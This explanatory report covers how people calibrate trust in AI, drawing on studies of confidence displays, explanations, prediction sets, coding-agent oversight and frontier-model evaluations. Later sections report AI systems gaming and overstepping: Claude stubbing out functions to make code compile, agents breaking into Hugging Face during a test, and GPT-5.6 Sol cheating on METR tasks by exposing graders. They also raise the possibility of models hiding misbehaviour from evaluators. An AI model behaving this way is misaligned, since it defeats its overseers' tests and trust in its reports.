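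People may trust a model's predictions more after being told its accuracy, even when the stated figure is no better than chance. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found this effect with a stated accuracy of 50 percent, among people using a model to help them spot deceptive hotel reviews. The effect almost disappeared when the statement also explained the figure as a frequency, such as 5 out of 10. The result may not be general, since Yin and colleagues saw no clear effect from a stated accuracy of 60 percent. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another study of spotting deception, found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement combined with guidelines.

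In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. The analogies made the figure clearer but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system or how well they did with it. One likely reason is that users can't tell from an accuracy of 90 percent which answers to reject.

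### Confidence in a single answer

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 crowd workers used facts such as age, occupation and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each made 40 predictions after 20 practice cases. Half of them also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 the model is correct on similar people.

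Without the model's confidence score, people followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Seeing the score made them follow it much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent and slightly less often when it was below 60 percent. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

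Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of 50 easy cases and 60 percent of 50 hard ones, or 75 out of 100. A user might sensibly accept its answers on the easy cases and decide the hard ones herself. If she is right on 54 percent of the hard cases, the total falls to 72. If she knows something the model doesn't and is right on 70 percent of them, it rises to 80. Confidence scores help most when the user is better than the system at the cases it is unsure about. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this advantage by hiding marital status, the most important fact, from one version of the model. That version was almost as accurate as the full one, and the participants' extra knowledge did not improve the final answers.

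A model's confidence scores also have to match how often it is right. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's scores did, but many classifiers' scores do not without adjustment. A user who sees "9 out of 10" cannot tell whether anyone has checked the score.

### Explanations

Explanations can raise users' accuracy without helping them notice when an AI is wrong, which is what many developers hope explanations will do. In earlier experiments, people with AI advice and explanations did better than people alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was so much better than the participants that it would have done better still without them. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI, which scored 87 percent by itself, so anything that persuaded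 people to agree with the AI would have raised their score.

Bansal and colleagues matched people and AI more evenly by choosing cases on which both were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and kept about 100 for each version of the experiment. The tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

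On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

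With book reviews, by contrast, most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see it make obvious mistakes. Of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30 percent said they mostly ignored the AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Explanations may be less persuasive to users who have seen the system make obvious mistakes.

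Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that included a counter-argument whenever the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. As with the English specifications, people preferred a display that did not make them significantly more accurate. For beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw expert-written versions of these explanations rated the AI helpful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

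Users may not notice whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people gave a highly accurate classifier an average trust rating of 2.7 whether its explanations were faithful or not. The model's accuracy influenced their trust more than the faithfulness of its explanations did.

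Clinicians can be misled too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Any explanations shown with the advice were saliency maps of the chest X-ray.

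| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the biased models. But they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this difference was not statistically significant. A hospital therefore can't assume that showing explanations to its doctors will protect patients from a biased model, and has to check for bias before doctors use the model.

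### Prediction sets

A system can give a short list of answers that probably contains the right one, instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the list so that it contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate.

Suppose a program identifies mushrooms from photographs and gives each species a probability. Its developers test it on nine photographs not used in training and record the probability it gives the correct species in each: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. For a tenth photograph from the same source, the correct species' probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the chance that it is lower than all nine others is 1 in 10. If the program lists every species with a probability of at least 0.20, the list will contain the correct one at least 90 percent of the time.

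More generally, with n test photographs and a permitted error rate α, the developers rank the probabilities from highest to lowest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Then

P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The list is longer when the program's prediction is less certain. If the program gives 0.97 to chanterelle, the list has one entry. If it gives 0.55 to chanterelle, 0.30 to the false chanterelle and less than 0.20 to everything else, the list has two, and the forager knows which species she must tell apart.

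The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, but users could easily miss two limits. It depends on new photographs coming from the same source as the test ones, so it may fail in another country or season. It is also an average over all mushrooms, so the lists can be right much less often for rare species, which might be the poisonous ones. If 80 of 100 mushrooms are common species and the lists are right for 99 percent of those, they can be right for only 54 percent of the rare ones and still reach 90 percent overall.

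Trials with people have given mostly encouraging results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people did better with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists with the same guarantee, which suggests that the varying length is useful. But in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), conformal lists were no better than a single answer or a fixed-length list on easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short.

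Designers must also decide whether users may choose an answer outside the system's list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) tested this with 2,751 people, who did better when they had to choose from the list. For the forager, that rule would be dangerous whenever the list leaves out the right answer. When one kind of error can be fatal, a gain in average accuracy doesn't justify stopping people from rejecting every option.

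### Confidence expressed in words

Chatbots usually answer in sentences, so users have to judge from the wording how sure the system is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its own answer.

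People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, for example by expressing uncertainty when it was low, brought people's estimates closer to the actual accuracy and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

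This is one of the more promising results because the information appears in the answer itself, where the user is already reading. This approach only works if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The participants estimated probabilities but did not have to act on them, so the experiment did not test whether they would have made better decisions.

### When people and AI do better together

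Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Adding the AI improved people's results when they outperformed it, but adding people made the AI's results worse when it outperformed them. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to take advice. Tasks that involved choosing between options, such as diagnoses, showed losses on average. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, did significantly better, but only about a tenth of the results came from them.

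These averages count every error equally. A human check that lowers average accuracy may still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors, but a safety case would have to show separately that it does. The meta-analysis does show that, contrary to a common assumption, adding a human reviewer to a good system does not necessarily make it safer. The reviewer can also overrule correct answers, which the formula for residual errors does not account for.

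### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people consider an answer before accepting it. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, advised 199 participants on how to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

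These participants accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But these participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop the safer design, though an employer or regulator could require it.

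### Static warnings

A warning that never changes takes much less work to provide. In Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi's *CRiDiT* (2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while hidden observers sometimes inserted errors. Software estimated each person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answers, and compared it with a score for the chatbot. If a person seemed to trust the chatbot too much, the screen showed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

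The estimate of the person's trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 occasions when only this warning appeared, and after 16 of 25 drops in the chatbot's quality. Ding and colleagues make no causal claim about the warning, because they had no comparison group without it and the observers chose when to intervene. The software's settings called for some message at 103 of the 144 recorded steps, so participants may have stopped noticing them. The study is too small to settle whether such warnings work, but its results don't support counting one as a safeguard.

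The study's software started every session with a score of 0.925 for the chatbot, its result on a general knowledge test. All 15 participants trusted the chatbot less than that, so the software classed them as too distrustful before they had asked a question. The message for that state told people they could rely on the system, even for legal and financial work that the test did not cover.

### Graded summaries of evidence

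*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) also proposes summarising the evidence behind a system in a small table. The table grades the system for a particular task from 1 to 4 in five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, level 1 means nobody knows how well the system does. At level 2, someone has measured its performance on a similar task, and at level 3, on the task itself, with an estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well users do with the system's help.

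The last requirement is valuable because meeting it takes evidence about the person and the system together. But the grades are easy to misread because they show how well developers have measured performance, not how good that performance is. A system with a thoroughly documented error rate of 30 percent could get a 4, and a user who knows star ratings from online shops might take that as a recommendation.

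Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the model on two combinations of system and task, which shows how to fill in the table. They report no experiment showing that users make better decisions with it. Until someone runs one, the grades are probably more useful to developers and buyers, who can ask what a number is based on, than to a person deciding whether to rely on a single answer.

### How far the experiments apply

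Most participants were crowd workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, could change the results. Professionals know more, which should help them judge the system's answer, but they also have less time per case. The study of clinicians suggests that expertise alone does not prevent overreliance, although its participants judged written cases with no real patients at risk.

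The AI systems in these experiments also make far more errors than most deployed systems. Bansal and colleagues' AI was wrong on 16 percent of the reviews and 35 percent of the logic questions, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A user of the allergy app might never find out that an answer was wrong. People may become less attentive when errors are rare, as in supervised driving, so a value of c from a short experiment is probably too high for long-term use.

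Some studies measure only what people say about their trust, although a safety argument depends on how people behave. In Newen, Bodemer and colleagues' *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people rated image classifiers for trustworthiness and reliability without using them to make decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not match it.

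Field studies avoid several of these problems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at the red ones before continuing. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. The clinics also trained and encouraged their staff to use the tool, so the result applies to the whole programme, and the effect of the coloured signals alone is unknown.

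## Coding agents: human review as the last check

The clinicians in Nairobi had to stop only for a red signal, but a developer who uses a coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes code, runs commands and corrects its own errors until the task is finished. The model is a learned system, but its output is ordinary code, so developers can read it, test it or prove things about it, as they would with a colleague's code.

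People check a coding agent's work at two points. While it works, they approve or refuse actions such as deleting a file, and afterwards they review the code it wrote. A bad edit can usually wait for the review, because the team can restore an earlier version. But if a command would delete a customer database, someone has to catch it before it runs.

### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

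Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

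By these figures, a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, and a user approves 86 percent of the dangerous ones and 97 percent of the others. About 1 in 1,120 approved commands is then dangerous, so the user's check barely reduces the risk. The interruptions also encourage people to turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether.

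People respond differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39 percent of these plans. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns a decision the developer probably cares about. The rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch 39 percent of the bad ones, because some rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach.

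### What replaced the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the permission prompts for individual and team customers with "auto mode". The agent can read files and edit the project without asking. A second model judges riskier actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. This model receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the developer.

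Anthropic tested auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. So c, the fraction of errors that people catch, was lower for the errors that auto mode missed, where a human check was most needed.

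Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode missed 17 percent. It often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the developer had agreed to the action. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

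### Reviewing more code than people can read

Most software teams review code through pull requests. A developer proposes a change, colleagues can comment on it, and someone then merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

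By April 2026, active developers were producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers calculated this from the 564 developers with at least three active months. Other things at the company also changed, so their main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, about 1.5 times. The added pull requests were larger than before and included more features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

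Review did not keep up. Pull requests across the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier percentages applied in early 2025, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more work in total while more code went unread.

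Other projects also lack review, though to varying degrees. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that about 80 percent of those without detectable AI use had a formal human review. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Comments per line fell for both kinds of code, so reviewers may also be reading human-written code less closely.

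### What merge and revert rates can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. A manager could take these figures as proof that less review had done no harm.

The merge rate can't prove this because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they relax their standards, they merge more bad code and the rate stays high. A revert is better evidence, but it happens only if someone notices the defect and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 4 in 100 changes contain a serious defect, the team notices half of these, and it reverts half of those it notices. The revert rate is then 1 in 100. If the defects double and the team notices only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 in 100.

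The researchers also found that in the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix in the same project than one for a new feature. But the number of bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Together, these measures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

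Research on such hidden problems has had mixed results. He et al. cite an earlier study in which the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects at first but made their code more complex in the long run. They also cite studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. But in a controlled experiment, developers who later extended code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain than code written without it.

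### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Most of its code was in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, as the only engineer on the translation, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so the company had an interest in the result.

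The change added more than a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need at least 2,000 hours to read them, or about a working year. Sumner read many of the files himself, with the old and new versions side by side, but relied on other evidence for the rest.

The most important evidence was Bun's test suite. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. The old code also served as a detailed specification, since the new version was supposed to do the same thing in almost the same way.

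At least two other copies of Claude checked every change for errors. They saw the new code without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection. Rust released the connection's memory immediately, although the library would still need it a moment later, which could have caused a crash. The code had compiled without errors, but a reviewing copy found the problem.

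Sumner also checked whether these reviewers were catching discrepancies, and changed their instructions when they weren't. At one stage, Claude was making code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, sometimes with a long comment to justify them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Copies of the same model may overlook the same errors, which weakens this form of review.

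### What happened after the port

Sumner released the new version in stages. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, an application hosting company that had been affected by a memory leak, ran the same test script on both versions, and one of its engineers said the Rust version handled the old failures perfectly. The first stable release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August.

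By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 errors that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Two of them show what the tests had missed:

- In Zig, a check called "assert" always runs the code inside it. The similar Rust check, "debug_assert!", disappears from the version that users receive. One such check contained a necessary step for updating web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' builds and sometimes failed for users.
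- The port used a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Even a careful reader could have missed the first error, because the two lines look almost the same. The second was easier to see, since a comment beside the number described it as a stand-in. The code with the second error passed every test, but a maintainer who read it would probably have rejected it.

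Later updates are weaker evidence about the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues, but an issue can be an old bug or a missing feature. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day later, fixed two new errors, at least one of which came from version 1.4.1 rather than the port.

The port seems to have succeeded for users, but few projects have evidence this strong. A team building something new has no old version to compare it with, and its agent may write the tests as well as the code. If the agent misunderstands the request, both can contain the same mistake, and every test will still pass.

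### Proving that generated code is correct

Developers can also ask the agent for a mathematical proof that its code meets a specification. A separate program, the proof checker, then examines every step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read the code or the proof to know that the code meets the specification, however unreliable the agent is. This method suits ordinary code better than neural networks, because programmers can divide ordinary code into small functions and prove each one separately.

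The Rust compiler already does something similar for memory errors. Nobody has to write a specification for these errors because they are the same in every program. The guarantee is incomplete in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some of the checking to the programmer. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks.

For anything specific to the application, a person has to judge the specification. Suppose an agent writes a function that transfers money between two accounts, and the specification requires the total amount of money to stay the same. A function that does nothing would satisfy it. A better specification, where b is a balance before the transfer and b′ the balance after it, is:

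if b(payer) ≥ amount, then b′(payer) = b(payer) − amount and b′(payee) = b(payee) + amount; otherwise no balance changes.

This still has at least three problems:

- If someone transfers money to their own account, the same balance would have to rise and fall. No code can do this, so the proof fails and the developer finds the problem.
- The amount could be negative. A customer who "pays" someone −50 pounds would take 50 pounds from them, and the proof would succeed.
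- The specification covers only one transfer. If a phone with a poor connection sends the same request twice, the customer pays twice, although each transfer is correct.

The developer now has to judge only a few lines instead of hundreds, but must notice what is missing from them, which many of Siu and colleagues' participants failed to do. A plain-language restatement, like the one in Amster and colleagues' tool, might help, but only if it mentioned negative amounts. Simple examples are probably the best protection, because anyone can see that a payment of −50 pounds is wrong.

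### A prototype, an internal tool and a payment system

The table gives one reasonable way to match the evidence for an agent's code to its use:

| | Prototype | Internal tool | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm from an error | Wasted time | Wrong reports or lost work, which staff can usually correct | Customers lose money, perhaps before anyone notices |
| What the agent may do | Anything inside an isolated computer without real data | Edit the project, but not change live data | Propose changes, which a person must release |
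| Evidence before use | The developer tries it | Automated tests and AI review, with a person reading the parts that change or delete data | Tests written independently of the agent, review by someone who knows the system, and proofs of the most important rules |
| Checks after release | None | Backups and error reports | Gradual release and daily comparison with bank records |

A company with too few reviewers can use such a division to decide which code they should read. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. A team that can properly review only 65 of 310 changes should spend its time on the payment code and leave the prototypes to automated checks. Without such a rule, reviewers may spread their attention evenly and approve most changes without comment.

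Code can also move from one category to another without anyone editing it. A developer may spend an afternoon building a prototype that calculates refunds, and colleagues may start using it for real customers the following week. It then needs the evidence required for a payment system, but it has only been tested and reviewed as a prototype. The team needs a rule that no prototype may connect to real accounts until someone has reviewed it for that use.

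## Frontier language models: capability levels, system cards and outside audits

The developers of the most capable language models, called frontier models, base the required safeguards on what a model is able to do. They sell the same model to people who will use it for homework, contracts, medical questions and sometimes attacks on computer networks, so they can't set separate requirements for each use, as a software team can when it requires more evidence for payment code than for a prototype.

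### Levels based on capability

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers adopt written policies for keeping the risks of frontier models acceptable. METR counts twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), each policy should set one threshold for danger and another for safeguards, and require the safeguards to reach the second if the model reaches the first. For example, a policy might require that if a model can break into 1 in 10 of a set of well-protected programs, the safeguards must block 99.9 percent of requests for such attacks.

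OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its thresholds include High and, above that, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
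- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Aircraft engineers start from a particular function and ask how bad its failure would be. OpenAI's conditions don't mention a function or how many customers would attempt an attack. Better performance can raise a model's capability level, so a new model may need stronger safeguards than its predecessor even if it makes fewer mistakes.

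In aviation, a level also determines how rigorous the evidence must be. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to having safeguards at each level, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework generally doesn't state how confident the company must be that they work. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

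### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the solutions in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced a web page that could take control of the computer that opened it, and a separate attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

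These successes are strong evidence of ability because an attack either works or doesn't. A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the model might succeed with better instructions or tools. A developer therefore needs more evidence to place a model below a threshold than above it, and OpenAI was sensible to strengthen its controls before it was certain.

The Critical rating required safeguards against two dangers: attackers who use Astra, and harmful actions that Astra takes without authorisation. Against attackers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests. On a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around such refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 percent. But an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is

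1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including programs that look for abuse across conversations. But the calculation shows why 91.5 percent would be too low for a safeguard used alone.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI drew on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule used in the driverless car calculations, a model that made no attempts in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate of 3 percent. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test.

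Users mainly notice these safeguards when they interrupt work. OpenAI warns that the checks may stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before continuing. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, most testers approved a dangerous command when a prompt like this appeared. Users may pay more attention to prompts they see less often, but OpenAI would have to measure that before counting user review as a safeguard.

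### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's capability by its 50 percent time horizon. Researchers estimate how long a skilled person would take on each of a set of software tasks, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run without stopping. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours, or it might fail.

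In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

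| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a 12-hour task ten times. It solves the task properly three times, fails without cheating three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if researchers count cheating as failure, 50 percent if they leave those attempts out and 70 percent if they count cheating as success. The horizon is shorter than 12 hours under the first rule, about 12 hours under the second and longer under the third.

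The low figure is the most useful to a company that wants to delegate work, because the company can't use a program that only appears to pass its tests. But the figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. For a security team, the cheating attempts are evidence of a dangerous skill, but counting them as successes doesn't show that the model could do 270 hours of ordinary programming. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of almost seven working weeks is therefore far outside the range of the test.

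Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the amount of cheating can depend on how the instructions are worded.

A headline that gave only "11 hours" would omit the scoring rule and the wide interval, and readers might use that number alone to rank the model against others. Transformer and eWeek put the measurement problem in their headlines, but left out METR's conclusion about risk, which a regulator would need most. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion partly on other test scores that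 OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI detected and reported incidents. This suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This possibility makes Astra's perfect result in the July-inspired test harder to interpret. METR argues that, without deep access to the company's internal systems, an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it.

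### What outside auditors could establish

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on such work.

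| Level | Access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and a little internal information, for weeks or a few months | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need expert prompting to bring out, whether staff follow written policies, and anything the company hides |
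| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training records, past incidents and staff interviews, for months | The auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Areas the auditors did not sample, undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring, for years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and compromised hardware |
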